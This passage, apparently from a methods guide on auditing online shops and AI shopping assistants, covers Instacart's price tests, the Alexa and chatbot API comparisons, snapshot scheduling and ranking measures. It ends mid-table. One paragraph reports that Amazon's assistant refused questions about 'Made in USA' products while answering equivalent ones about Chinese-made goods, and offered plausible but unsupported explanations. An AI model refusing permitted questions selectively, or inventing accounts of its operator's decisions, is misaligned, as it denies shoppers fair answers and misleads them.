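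The distinction between random and personalized pricing matters in law. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, requires companies to tell customers when they use personal data to affect prices. In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a similar policy. PBS's *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* reports that businesses would have to disclose the practice and the types of data behind it. A company that assigns prices at random could argue that it uses no personal data. In a letter on the Senate Democrats' website, Senate minority leader Chuck Schumer asked for a broader rule that would require an on-screen label whenever shoppers are placed in a pricing test, including a random one.

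Many customers seem to object to being charged different prices, however the shop sets them. In a September 2025 Consumer Reports survey, cited by James (2026) in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, 72% of respondents who had used Instacart in the past year did not want it to charge different users different prices for any reason.

### What happened after the Instacart test

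The organisations published their findings on 9 December 2025. On 22 December, Instacart announced an immediate end to retailers' item price tests on its platform. Fortune quotes the company as saying the tests had left some people questioning its prices, which was "not okay". Retailers could still set different prices for different stores. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* adds that retailers and brands could keep testing promotions and discounts. Two shoppers could therefore still pay different amounts for the same eggs if only one gets a coupon, so a new audit would need to record discounts and crossed-out prices along with the item price.

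Instacart agreed on 18 December 2025 to pay $60 million in a settlement with the FTC over its advertising of free delivery and its membership programme. The settlement did not cover the price tests. Vimal (2025), in *FTC launches inquiry into Instacart's AI-led pricing tool*, relays a Reuters report that the agency had separately demanded information about Eversight. The FTC declined to confirm an investigation, though it told Consumer Reports it was "disturbed" by what it had read. Instacart's financial report for the quarter to June 2026 describes the $60 million order in its notes on legal proceedings, but no outcome concerning the price tests.

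On 28 October 2026, the FTC (2026) opened a wider inquiry into personalized pricing. It ordered nine companies, including Instacart, DoorDash, Target and Walmart, to explain which data and tools they use to set prices. Law360's *Tech Prices, Driver Networks Hang Over DoorDash Tie-Up* reports that DoorDash was by then planning to buy Instacart for about $17 billion. The inquiry is a market study and involves no allegation that any of the companies broke the law. They have 45 days from receiving the order to respond, so their answers are due around mid-December. As of early December, the FTC had announced no findings against Instacart over its price tests.

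## The same query on two interfaces

A platform may also give different answers depending on the interface, the channel through which a person or program reaches it. An Amazon customer can use the website, the mobile app or the voice assistant Alexa, and programs can query many chatbots through an API (application programming interface). To compare two interfaces, an auditor sends the same query through both at the same moment and compares the answers. Answers to identical requests may vary more on one interface than on the other, so the auditor has to measure this noise on both.

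### Alexa and Amazon's Indian website

*Alexa, in you, I trust!* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) compared Alexa's choices with the results on Amazon's Indian website. When a customer asked an Amazon Echo speaker to buy something, Alexa offered a single product. It usually gave a short reason for the choice and put the product in the customer's cart.

The researchers started from the 100 most common searches on Amazon and expanded them to 1,000 queries with search suggestions and phrases from product pages. For each query, their software did the following:

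1. It turns the query into speech and plays "Alexa, buy me a ..." to an Echo speaker.
2. As soon as it has sent the voice request, it searches for the same product on Amazon's website in a desktop browser.
3. It saves the details of the product that Alexa put in the cart and of the products in the search results.
4. It downloads the transcript of Alexa's answer, including the reason for the choice.

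Both requests came from one account with Prime, Amazon's paid membership, and had the same IP address and delivery address. Differences in membership or location therefore can't explain why the two answers differed. The researchers ignored sponsored results, so the "top" desktop result was the first organic one, even if ads appeared above it.

In 68% of cases, Alexa did not choose the top desktop result. The share depended on the reason Alexa gave. It called 662 products "Amazon's Choice", a label that Amazon gives to well-rated, well-priced products that can ship immediately, and 251 products "a top result". For the other 87, it gave reasons such as "the best selling option". The two main groups ranked as follows on the desktop site:

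| Place among the desktop results | "Amazon's Choice" | "A top result" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 39% | 19% |
| Second to fifth | 35% | 29% |
| Sixth or lower on the first page | 18% | 25% |
| Missing from the first page | 8% | 26% |

The team also asked 100 people where they would expect to find "a top result". Of these, 62% said in first place and 33% said among the first five. The team adopted the majority's reading and reported that Alexa's use of the phrase conflicted with it in 81% of cases. That standard is strict, because "a top result" can also mean one of several. About 48% of the products met the looser standard of being among the first five. But 66 of the 251 products weren't on the first page at all, so they fit neither reading.

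### Which product shoppers preferred

Customers would have had little reason to complain if Alexa's choices were better than the top desktop results. To test whether they were, Dash and colleagues took 30 queries for which the two products differed and asked the same 100 people which they would rather buy. Each participant judged ten pairs, based on each product's title, price, average rating and number of ratings.

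Participants chose the top desktop result 73.2% of the time. For 22 of the 30 queries, more than 60% of participants preferred the desktop product, and for two queries a similar majority preferred Alexa's. The remaining six had no clear winner. The count of queries is safer to rely on than the 73.2%, because the 1,000 choices cover only 30 pairs of products.

Participants did not see when each product would arrive. The "Amazon's Choice" label is meant to indicate fast shipping, among other things, so the survey may have hidden an advantage of some of Alexa's choices. Most participants were men in their twenties who knew Amazon well, and they weren't spending their own money. The survey is still decent evidence that Alexa wasn't usually picking better products from further down the page.

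### The exposure score

Alexa departs less from the desktop ranking when it chooses the second product on the page than when it chooses the twentieth. Dash and colleagues therefore calculated how much attention each of Alexa's choices would have received on the website.

They assumed that a shopper starts at the top and clicks on each product with a probability of 35%, stopping at the first click. The figure of 35% comes from a marketing article about how many Amazon shoppers click on the first result. A shopper reaches the second product only after passing over the first, which has a probability of 0.65. The probability of reaching rank r is 0.65^(r−1). Alexa presents its chosen product to every customer, so the researchers set that product's exposure to 1 and subtracted its exposure on the website:

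score = 1 − 0.65^(r−1)

The score is the chance that a desktop shopper would have stopped before reaching the product Alexa chose.

| Rank on the website | Chance of reaching it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.12 | 0.88 |

The average score was 0.52 over all queries, 0.43 for products described as "Amazon's Choice" and 0.68 for those described as "a top result".

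These numbers depend heavily on the assumed click rate. If shoppers had a 20% chance of clicking each product, they would look further down the page, and a product at rank 6 would score 0.67 instead of 0.88. The score is therefore useful for ranking cases by severity, but not for measuring lost attention.

The two interfaces can also treat sellers differently when the score is 0. If Alexa always chose the top desktop result, every score would be 0, but the seller in second place, whom 65% of desktop shoppers would have reached, would get no attention from voice customers. The score measures whether Alexa picked the website's top-ranked product and leaves out the effect of offering only one product.

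The researchers repeated the calculation with the products on the page sorted first by price, then separately by customer rating. The average scores rose to 0.87 and 0.79, so Alexa rarely chose the cheapest or best-rated product. But these scores are little help in comparing the two interfaces, because the website's top result may not have been the cheapest or best-rated either. A fair comparison would score the top desktop result by the same rule.

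### Weak points of the Alexa comparison

The study ran only one desktop search for each voice request, so it can't show how often two simultaneous desktop searches would have returned different top products. If they would have differed 10% of the time, an assistant that always chose the top result of its own search would have missed the recorded top product in 10% of cases, even with no difference between the interfaces. The 68% therefore includes any mismatches caused by the top result varying between identical searches.

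Unstable search results are unlikely to account for most of the mismatch between Alexa's choices and the top search results. When the team repeated 100 of the queries 14 times over two weeks, the results changed fairly little. Even if noise had changed the top result in 10% of searches, Alexa's choice would still have differed from the noise-free top result in at least 58% of cases. Instability is an even less likely explanation for the 66 missing products, because each would have had to drop off the first page between two nearly simultaneous requests.

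The two requests also differed in wording. The voice request began with "buy me a", which signals that the customer wants to order now, whereas someone who types "hiking backpack" may only be browsing. Alexa might reasonably favour products that ship quickly for the first customer. Typing the full sentence into the website would have helped to separate the effect of the wording from that of the interface. Speech recognition errors can also change the query, which is a good reason to save the transcripts.

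Using one account kept the comparison simple, but one account can't represent all customers. A customer without Prime might have got different products from Alexa, from the website or from both. Running 1,000 queries doesn't fix this, since they all came from the same account. The queries also had limited variety, because they were derived from 100 common searches and 449 of them were for electronics or computer accessories.

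Finally, each product that Alexa put in the cart may have influenced later searches on the account, a form of carry-over. Alexa sometimes used the account's history, since it gave "based on order history" as a reason when the account had made the same request before. The comparison would suffer little if the cart affected both interfaces equally, but if it affected only Alexa, the gap between them could have grown or shrunk during the study. One way to check would be to run the queries in a different random order on a second account.

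### Phones and desktop computers

The mobile and desktop versions of a shop are also separate interfaces. Hannak and colleagues included both in their 2014 browser tests.

On most days, Home Depot showed phone users more expensive products than desktop users, with almost no overlap between the two. It returned 24 products per page to desktop browsers and Android phones but 48 to iPhones. Page length alone can lower the Jaccard index. If an iPhone page contained all 24 desktop products plus 24 others, the index would be 24/48, or 0.5. Auditors can avoid this by comparing the same number of results from the top of each page, as the team did when it measured steering. But the difference in length can't explain an overlap near zero, and Android pages were the same length as desktop pages.

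The experiment duplicated only a desktop browser, so the phone results could have been very noisy. But on a few days, including 22 April, all browsers received identical results. If the mobile site had constantly shuffled its products, it would not have matched the desktop site on those days. Home Depot also showed Android users different prices on about 6% of products. Those prices were only about $0.41 higher on average, and the team couldn't find out why they differed.

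Travelocity, a travel site, changed its results for iPhones but not for Android phones. iPhone users got slightly different hotels in a very different order, and prices were about $15 lower on roughly 5% of hotels. Travelocity did not disclose the discount on the page. The researchers had added the Android browser partway through the experiment to check whether the change applied to phones in general. They could easily have reported a discount for mobile users if they had tested only an iPhone, and would have missed the change if they had tested only an Android phone.

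Results may also differ between a phone's browser and a shop's app. The 2014 experiment tested only mobile websites, so it provides no evidence about apps.

### Chatbots and their APIs

Auditors like APIs because a program can send thousands of questions, choose the model and fix its settings. But customers use the website or app, so an audit through the API is useful to customers only if the API gives answers similar to the ones they see there.

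Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues tested this in September 2026. They submitted each of their 117 shopping questions three times to each of five interfaces: ChatGPT's website and API, Gemini's website and API, and Google Search with its AI Overviews. The 1,755 requests produced 1,536 responses. In nearly all the missing cases, the team could not recover an AI Overview from a Google search.

Each website session started logged out, with a new browser profile and a Dutch IP address. As soon as the software had captured the website's answer, it sent the same question to the matching API. The median delay between the end of the website's answer and the API question was 0.17 seconds. The two questions were further apart than that, but there was still little time for the web to change in between.

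The researchers then compared the sources that the answers displayed, not the products that the websites and APIs recommended. The table shows the average overlap, measured by the Jaccard index. A domain is a whole site, such as techradar.com, and a page is a single article or listing on it.

| Sources compared | Website and API | Two website requests | Two API requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, domains | 12.0% | 26.0% | 37.9% |
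| ChatGPT, pages | 4.8% | 18.1% | 13.3% |
| Gemini, domains | 14.8% | 29.8% | 43.0% |
| Gemini, pages | 11.9% | 28.4% | 34.1% |

When the researchers asked the ChatGPT website the same question twice, the two answers shared only 26.0% of their domains. Most of the disagreement behind the 12.0% overlap between the website and the API would therefore have occurred without any change of interface.

The repeat overlaps alone would be just as misleading. They show that results on both interfaces vary a lot, but not whether both draw from the same set of sources. If the website and the API selected sources in the same way, all three overlaps would be about equal. But the overlap between the website and the API was clearly lower than either repeat overlap, which is evidence that they select sources differently.

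The gap depends on which interface's repeats serve as the baseline. It is 14 percentage points against repeats on ChatGPT's website and 26 points against repeats on its API. It is 20 points against the average of the two repeat overlaps, about 32%. The same calculation for Gemini's domains gives 22 points.

These gaps are probably somewhat too small. The repeats were hours apart, while the website and API requests were close together, and repeats made at the same moment would probably have agreed more.

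The differences are more convincing because the same sites kept appearing more often on the same interface, which random variation wouldn't produce. YouTube appeared in Gemini's API answers 44.4 percentage points more often than in its website answers, and Reddit 29.1 points more often. ChatGPT's API showed manufacturers' sites such as nvidia.com more often than its website did, and technology magazines less often. An auditor who used only ChatGPT's API would have overestimated how often shoppers see advice that cites the companies selling the products.

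The researchers could not determine why the interfaces differ. ChatGPT's logged-out website did not show which model had answered. When asked, ChatGPT named the model the researchers were using in the API, but they could not verify this. Location was also hard to match. They could set the user's location to Amsterdam in OpenAI's API, but Gemini's API had no such setting.

### Trying to make an API behave like the website

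If the differences came from hidden settings, an auditor could copy those settings and keep using the API. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tried this with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They asked standard test questions instead of requesting shopping advice, so most answers were simply right or wrong.

The researchers synchronized their queries more closely than in the shopping study. For each question, the software opened a session for every model on both interfaces. It waited until every session had its model selected and the question loaded, then submitted everything within seconds. The researchers ran the whole procedure five times.

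The APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average than the chatbots' websites. Two API answers to the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% for the websites. This variation is small enough that a gap of a few points is measurable. In the shopping study, where repeated answers shared only a minority of their sources, a gap that small would have been hard to detect with 117 questions.

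An average gap of 3.4 points can change which model looks better. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant 92.8% to 91.5% through the API but lost 90.8% to 93.9% on ChatGPT's website.

The team then added published versions of the chatbots' system prompts, the hidden instructions that a company puts before the user's question. This made repeated API answers about as inconsistent as the website's, but it barely changed the accuracy gap. The average gap per test, regardless of which interface did better, was 6.5 points before and 6.4 points after. Changing the randomness of the answers didn't help either, and giving the models more or less room to reason mattered in only one test. The companies may have run different versions of a model on the two interfaces, which would explain why no setting closed the gap. Even with matching settings, an auditor has to check the API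 against the website before using it as a stand-in.

### Amazon's newer assistants

Amazon has replaced the kind of shopping assistant that the 2022 study tested. Its first shopping chatbot, Rufus, had its own icon in the app. Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reports that Alexa for Shopping replaced Rufus in May 2026 and answers some queries typed into the ordinary search bar. An auditor who types a query into Amazon's website can therefore no longer assume that the response will be a ranked list, and has to record whether the assistant answered before comparing the recommendations.

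*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) reports an audit of Rufus, Amazon's chatbot. The researchers typed 720 questions by hand into Amazon's mobile app, using a new account and clearing the chat history after every question. Rufus gave worse answers to several dialects of English. When a question about a product left out the verb, as in "This jacket machine washable?", Rufus wrongly searched for other products 69% of the time. When the same questions included "is", it answered incorrectly only 6% of the time. The researchers did not repeat their questions because Rufus had consistently given the same answer to the same question. ChatGPT behaved very differently in 2026, which is another reason to measure noise separately on each interface.

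Because Rufus had no public API, Harvey and colleagues also built a copy of it. They gave an OpenAI model instructions that someone had posted online as Rufus's, though they could not confirm that the instructions were genuine. The copy matched the real Rufus more than 90% of the time in whether it expressed uncertainty, for example by asking for clarification.

That figure needs a baseline too. If two chatbots each expressed uncertainty about a random 5% of questions, independently of each other, they would still agree on about 90.5% of questions (0.95² + 0.05²), because both would usually be sure. Better evidence that the copy behaves like Rufus is that it also did worse on the dialects. But it had no access to Amazon's catalogue, so it couldn't show which products Rufus would recommend or whether its answers were correct.

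In *Made in America, Hidden by AI*, Meyer and Harris (2026) tested Amazon's Alexa for Shopping and Walmart's Sparky. They looked for products whose titles or listings said "Made in USA" but also named another country of origin. They report that Amazon's assistant refused questions about "Made in USA" products but answered equivalent questions about products made in China. Amazon disputes the report's conclusions, according to News 12's *Columbia report questions how Amazon, Walmart AI shopping tools handle* (2026).

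Other auditors can check the difference between the refused and answered questions by repeating both. The report also relies on the assistants' own explanations that the companies had made a business decision not to act. These are much weaker evidence, because a chatbot can produce a plausible explanation without any information about the company's decisions.

None of these audits compares Alexa for Shopping with Amazon's ranked search results, so the 68% figure from 2022 is not evidence of how often the two agree today.

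### Two requests on each interface

In the general two-by-two design, the auditor sends the same query twice through each interface, making all four requests simultaneously. To repeat the Alexa study this way, an auditor would need two desktop browsers and two smart speakers, with the speakers far enough apart that neither picks up the question meant for the other.

If A₁ and A₂ are the two answers from one interface and B₁ and B₂ the two from the other, there are six pairs to compare. Two pairs measure noise, and the other four also contain any difference between the interfaces:

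excess = average of D(A₁, B₁), D(A₁, B₂), D(A₂, B₁) and D(A₂, B₂) − average of D(A₁, A₂) and D(B₁, B₂)

As before, D is the distance between two answers. If each possible answer appears as often on one interface as on the other, the excess is zero on average, however noisy the interfaces are.

An auditor needs a twin on each interface, as an invented example shows. Suppose an assistant always recommends the same lamp, while the website puts that lamp on top half the time and a different lamp the other half. The assistant and the website disagree in 50% of comparisons, and so do two website searches. An auditor who duplicated only the website search would subtract 50 from 50 and find no difference between the interfaces. Two requests to the assistant never disagree, so the average noise across both interfaces is 25%, and subtracting it from 50% leaves an excess of 25 percentage points.

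If one account makes all four requests, they share the same history, but a product that one request puts in the cart could affect the others. Using four matched accounts avoids this within a round. The auditor should then randomly reassign the accounts to the interfaces for each query, which uses every account on both interfaces and spreads the cart additions across all four. Otherwise, if one account always used the smart speaker and happened to be in an unusual test bucket, the bucket's effect would look like an effect of voice shopping. Reassignment may not be enough if the platform runs separate tests on each interface, in which case the auditor needs more accounts.

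The measure of distance has to suit both interfaces. The Jaccard index doesn't work for comparing a voice assistant that names one product with a website that lists 50, because the index is only 1/50, or 0.02, even if the page includes that product. A simpler measure, whether the first product is the same, works for all six pairs. The auditor can also record whether the assistant's product appears among the first five results or anywhere on the page. Before collecting data, the auditor should decide whether a different colour or size counts as a different product, and whether to include sponsored results.

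Some queries return no recommendation, as when Google shows no AI Overview. The auditor should report how often this happens on each interface, since dropping those queries limits the comparison to queries that return recommendations on both.

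## Repeated snapshots: separating random variation, change over time and real differences

Simultaneous requests measure noise at one moment. To find out whether a difference lasts, an auditor has to repeat the same queries and compare the stored results from each round, called snapshots. Many shop audits skip this step. *Auditing the Grid-Based Placement of Private Label Products*, which used 20 snapshots, notes that earlier studies of Amazon's own brands had not checked whether their findings held over time.

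Results from two different days can differ because of random variation, real changes at the shop, or both, so repeating the queries doesn't replace the twin account.

### Three comparisons

Suppose an auditor runs 100 product searches on two consecutive Mondays. On both days, a desktop reference account, its twin and a phone account send each search at the same time. The overlaps in this table are invented. Distance is 1 minus the Jaccard index.

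| Comparison | What can cause differences | Average Jaccard index | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same moment, same settings (reference and twin) | Noise | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Different moments, same settings (reference on both Mondays) | Noise and change over time | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Same moment, different settings (reference and phone) | Noise and the effect of the phone | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Subtracting the noise leaves 0.15 for the phone and 0.25 for a week's change, so both made a difference.

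An auditor without a twin might use the repeated desktop search to measure noise. The phone's distance of 0.30 is smaller than the 0.40 between the two desktop searches, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that the phone had no effect. An auditor who searched on the desktop one Monday and on the phone the next could make the opposite mistake, because the results would be about 0.40 apart even if the device had no effect.

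The TikTok audit by Pecher and colleagues includes a comparison of this second kind. Accounts that followed one side of US politics showed no drift towards either side in September 2025. Accounts that followed both sides drifted slightly towards left-leaning videos in January 2026. Both the type of account and the date changed, so either could explain the difference between the two groups. The researchers suggest that events in the United States may explain part of the drift.

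An auditor who sends all three requests in every round can estimate the noise and the effect in each snapshot and see whether the effect comes and goes. On Home Depot, the usual gap between phones and desktops disappeared on 22 April 2014, so Hannak and colleagues would have missed it if they had tested the site only on that day.

### The Alexa snapshots

Dash and colleagues, who found that Alexa usually did not select the top desktop result, took 14 snapshots of 100 popular queries over two weeks. On average, consecutive snapshots shared about eight of their top ten desktop results. This corresponds to the mean Jaccard index of 0.70, since two lists of ten that share k products have an index of k/(20 − k). For 88% of the queries, at least seven products stayed in the top ten from one snapshot to the next.

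Alexa chose the top desktop result in 35% of these 1,400 cases, compared with 32% in the main data. Among the products it called "a top result", fewer than 20% ranked first on the website, similar to the main data. The snapshots are good evidence that the overall pattern persisted for two weeks and that the main data didn't come from an unusual day. Little can be inferred from the gap between 32% and 35%, because the repeated queries were the most popular ones and the main data covered many others.

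The researchers went further and concluded that the data contained "minimal stochasticity", meaning very little randomness. The snapshots can't establish this, because an index of 0.70 fits two different explanations. If Amazon's catalogue and ranking rules stayed the same throughout, the two products that changed each time did so at random, and two simultaneous searches would have differed by just as much. If new stock and new prices caused all the changes, two simultaneous searches would have returned identical lists.

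The same problem affects the top position, which matters most for the comparison with Alexa. For more than 80% of the queries, at most three products held the top desktop position over the 14 snapshots. Suppose a query had exactly three. If one product led for the first five snapshots, another for the next five and the third for the last four, two simultaneous searches might always have shown the same top product. If the shop instead picked one of the three at random for each search, the two searches would have shown different top products two-thirds of the time.

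Noise that varies from one request to the next is unlikely to exceed the total difference between consecutive snapshots. This rough upper limit doesn't cover lasting differences between accounts, because all the data came from one account.

### Random variation or gradual change

Comparing only consecutive snapshots also doesn't show how much the results change over the long run. Suppose each list of ten products keeps, on average, 82% of the previous one, and products that leave never return. After 13 steps, an average of fewer than one of the original products would remain (10 × 0.82¹³ ≈ 0.8). If the same dozen products keep moving in and out of the list instead, the first and last lists could still share eight.

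An auditor can distinguish these cases by comparing every pair of snapshots and grouping the pairs by the time between them. If the overlap is about 0.70 whether the snapshots are one day or 13 days apart, the results are varying around a stable list. If it falls from 0.70 to 0.40 as the gap grows, the list is changing. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) used this approach on 73 rounds of Google searches and found that similarity fell steadily as the gap widened.

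Daily snapshots may be too far apart to show how much of the variation is random. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) tracked AI search answers for about 45 days and found that the sources cited on consecutive days had an average Jaccard index of only 0.34 to 0.42. The paper leaves open whether the cause was outside change, such as algorithm updates, or the randomness built into language models.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) got closer to an answer by sampling at two frequencies. Sielinski, who works for IQRush, a vendor in this field, sent 200 questions on each of three product topics to Google's Gemini, OpenAI's SearchGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity once a day for nine days. Sielinski also sent the questions about running gear to all three services every ten minutes for about four hours.

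Even within those four hours, the Runner's World website's share of Gemini's citations ranged from 5.3% to 7.7%. Web pages rarely change much in ten minutes, so most of this variation must have come from Gemini. In the daily data, National Geographic received about 3% of Gemini's citations on bird feeders on the first day and almost none on the other eight, so an audit of the first day alone would have misrepresented the rest.

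For web articles, snapshots taken ten minutes apart are a reasonable substitute for simultaneous ones. They work less well for shops, where stock and prices can change within minutes.

### Planning the schedule

How often to take snapshots depends on what the auditor wants to learn. Several rounds in one day show short-term variation, while weekly rounds over a few months show whether a finding lasts. An auditor can do both, for example by running hourly rounds on one day each month and a single round in each of the other weeks.

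Time of day matters most for sponsored results. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) repeated each Amazon search every three hours from April 2024 to April 2025, because the sponsored products shown depend on who wins the ad auctions. An audit that always runs at 9 a.m. captures only morning results, but varying the start time from day to day avoids this without adding requests.

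Sales events such as Black Friday change prices, stock and advertising at once. Accounts that search at the same time can still be compared during a sale, although the measured effect may not hold at other times. Before-and-after comparisons need a reference account tracked over the same weeks, because otherwise changes caused by the sale can be mistaken for effects of what the accounts did in between.

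When a product sells out, the ranking of other products can change too. *Beyond Pairwise Learning-To-Rank*, a 2025 paper on Airbnb's ranking system, explains that when a model scores each listing in relation to the others, any change in the set can alter the remaining scores. Airbnb added a second score, calculated separately for each listing, to make its results more stable. At a shop with a similar model, one sold-out lamp could reorder a whole page of lamps. An auditor can identify some of these cases by recording which of the missing products are out of stock.

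The order of the queries can also distort the results. If "lamps" always runs first and "chairs" always runs three hours later, a difference between the two categories may be due to the time of day. With a fixed order, each query also follows the same one every time, so any carry-over from the previous query recurs in every snapshot and looks like a stable feature of the results. Sielinski suspects that question order affected the SearchGPT data, because similar questions may have clustered together. Auditors can address these problems by shuffling the queries for every round but giving all accounts the same order within a round, so that the accounts still run each search simultaneously.

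The platform may also change its site or ranking rules during the study. *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets* (2026) reports that Etsy began giving some US listings priority in search in October 2024, as part of changing how shipping prices count. Snapshots from that September and November would have come from before and after the change. The same paper notes that Chinese ministries called in 2026 for platforms to give product quality and service more weight when directing customers to sellers, so rankings there may also be changing.

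Technical updates to a site can make its rankings appear to change when they haven't. While Mosnar and colleagues were repeating earlier audits of TikTok, the structure of the site's pages changed several times and differed between countries. A script written for the old layout might miss half the products on a shop's new page, and the overlap with earlier snapshots would then drop sharply even if customers saw the same products as before. Auditors should save the complete pages so they can reprocess them with a corrected script, and watch for sudden changes in the number of products per page. If the ranking rules change on a known date, it's best to analyse the snapshots from before and after that date separately.

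### Stable differences that are still random

A difference that appears in every snapshot can come from a lasting random assignment rather than the feature under test. Expedia, for example, kept test accounts in randomly assigned buckets for about three weeks in April 2014.

Price tests can produce the same pattern. Instacart said the prices in its randomized tests did not change from minute to minute. Two shoppers in different test groups who compared prices every ten minutes for an hour would probably have found the same gap each time, and might have taken that as proof that the company was charging one of them more for a reason other than random assignment.

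Repeating the test with new accounts is more informative here than taking more snapshots with the old ones. Suppose a shop randomly shows half of its visitors expensive products and the other half cheap ones. The chance that a new Mac account is assigned to the expensive group and its Windows counterpart to the cheap one is 1 in 4. The chance of this happening with five new pairs in a row is about 1 in 1,000, however many snapshots each pair collects. The matching repeats in the TikTok audit by Mosnar and colleagues each used new accounts.

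### How quickly findings expire

That agreement between repeats is little evidence that the results hold over the longer term. Mosnar and colleagues ran their tests in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after Boeker and Urman's study, the main one they were repeating. The earlier study had found that following a creator influenced TikTok's recommendations most, and that watching a video had about as much influence as liking it. In 2025, watching had the strongest effect. Earlier work had also found little extra effect once an account watched more than 75% of a video, but in 2025, accounts that watched videos four times got clearly more videos on the same topics.

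The findings agreed more closely with one older result. About 36% of the recommended videos matched the interests the researchers had assigned to their accounts, within the 30% to 50% range another team reported in 2024.

The replication can't establish that TikTok changed its algorithm. Some accounts in the earlier research had watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the others, which could have made watching look less important. In 2025, likes and follows on the website may not have registered. The videos had also changed. One of the original tests involved a sports event that was long over, so the team had to choose new interests. Because the earlier teams had not released the videos their accounts encountered, nobody can tell whether the algorithm changed or only the content.

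The noise may also have changed between the two studies. Two identical accounts had an average similarity of 35% in the original study but only 10% in the new one, so an auditor who relied on the old figure could have mistaken noise for strong personalization. But the drop is uncertain, because the 2025 paper reports a similarity of 25% to 38% for the matching US accounts in its location tests. Either way, it's safer to measure the noise in each audit than to reuse a figure from an old one.

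The replication took about nine person-months of work over five months, partly because the published code for one study was incomplete and the code for another was no longer available. With this much work involved, few findings will be retested unless the original auditors make it easier by releasing their code, queries and saved results.

Findings about shops can go out of date even faster, sometimes because of the audit itself. Associated Press' *Instacart ends program where users see different prices for the same item* (2025) reports that Instacart had offered its price-testing service since 2023 and ended it 13 days after the audit came out. Consumer Reports credits the investigation with prompting the decision. If a team had repeated the study in January 2026 and found equal prices, that would not have refuted the original finding.

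### Dating the claims

An audit should give the dates when it collected its data, because the publication date can be misleading. The TikTok audit by Pecher and colleagues appeared in March 2026, but 64 of its 68 accounts ran in September 2025. The researchers say their results are tied to that period and that measuring long-term drift would take months. Hannak and colleagues also limited their findings to spring 2014 and warned that the sites might change their algorithms.

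Auditors should state the finding with the same limits. "The shop shows phone users more expensive lamps" describes the present and implies that the difference will continue. The data could support a narrower claim: "In 12 weekly snapshots between 7 September and 23 November 2026, the shop's US mobile site showed our logged-out accounts more expensive lamps than its desktop site did." If the difference appeared in only nine of the 12 snapshots, the auditors should report that.

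An auditor who wants to make a claim about the present has to keep measuring. Running a small set of queries every month with a reference account, a twin and a treatment account takes far fewer resources than a full replication. If the difference between the treatment and reference accounts shrinks to the noise level for several months in a row, the auditor should rerun the full audit or describe the finding as a past result.

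## Comparing ranked lists and testing the difference

To judge whether two pages of products differ by more than noise, an auditor has to express the difference as a number and then work out how often chance alone would produce a number at least that large. There are several ways to measure the difference, and the same two pages can be similar by one measure and very different by another.

### Four measures on one pair of pages

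These are the first five results of an invented search for desk lamps, from a desktop reference account and an account on a phone:

| Rank | Reference page | Phone page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ($20) | C ($60) |
| 2 | B ($30) | A ($20) |
| 3 | C ($60) | B ($30) |
| 4 | D ($40) | F ($80) |
| 5 | E ($25) | D ($40) |

The pages share four of the six different lamps, so their Jaccard index, which ignores order, is 4/6, or 0.67.

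Kendall's tau measures whether the shared products appear in the same order. The four shared lamps form six pairs. Four pairs have the same order on both pages, while A and C, and B and C, have swapped places:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs = (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33

Strictly, tau works only for lists with identical contents, as Corsi and Urbano (2024) point out in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*. Auditors can get around this by dropping products that appear on only one page, such as E and F here. But if two pages share only two products, tau can only be 1 or −1, so auditors should report the number of shared products with it.

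Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, proposed rank-biased overlap (RBO) for lists that are incomplete or share only some items. It starts with the agreement at each depth d, which is the number of products that both top-d lists contain, divided by d. For the lamps, the agreements at depths 1 to 5 are 0, 1/2, 1, 3/4 and 4/5. RBO is their weighted sum:

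RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + p³A₄ + …)

The persistence p is the chance that a shopper who has looked at one product goes on to the next. The shopper looks at an average of five products when p = 0.8 and ten when p = 0.9. RBO therefore gives the most weight to the top of the page, like the exposure score in the Alexa study.

RBO sums agreement over infinitely many depths, but a results page has only a limited number of results. With p = 0.8, the first five depths contribute 0.35. If agreement stays at 4/5 further down, RBO is 0.61. It would be 0.50 if the unseen results had nothing in common, and 0.68 if they matched as well as possible. Most studies report only the 0.61 figure, but the range shows how much the score depends on uncollected results.

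The fourth measure, normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), normally shows whether a search engine puts relevant results near the top. Hannak and colleagues used price in place of relevance to detect steering. If gᵢ is the price of the product at rank i on a page of k results,

DCG = g₁ + g₂/log₂2 + g₃/log₂3 + … + gₖ/logₖ′, where logₖ′ = log₂k

The reference page has a DCG of 118.6 and the phone page 156.2. To normalize these scores, the auditor pools the products from all accounts and sorts them from most to least expensive to find the most expensive possible page. Here that page is F, C, D, B, E, with a DCG of 191.0. Dividing by 191.0 gives an nDCG of 0.62 for the reference page and 0.82 for the phone page, so the phone page has more expensive lamps near the top.

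The formula gives the first two ranks equal weight because log₂2 is 1, so swapping the products in them doesn't change the score. One $900 lamp could largely determine the score. The score also rises when a shop swaps in expensive products without reordering the others. In the example, most of the gap comes from F replacing E. With only the four shared lamps, the phone page's lead narrows to 118.9 against 107.9. If a shop charges two accounts different prices for the same lamp, the auditor should use one price for both, or nDCG will reflect price discrimination as well as steering.

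### When the measures disagree

Suppose the shop moves lamp F from fourth to first place on the phone page and leaves the other lamps in order.

| Measure | Question it answers | F in fourth place | F in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | Do the pages contain the same products? | 0.67 | 0.67 |
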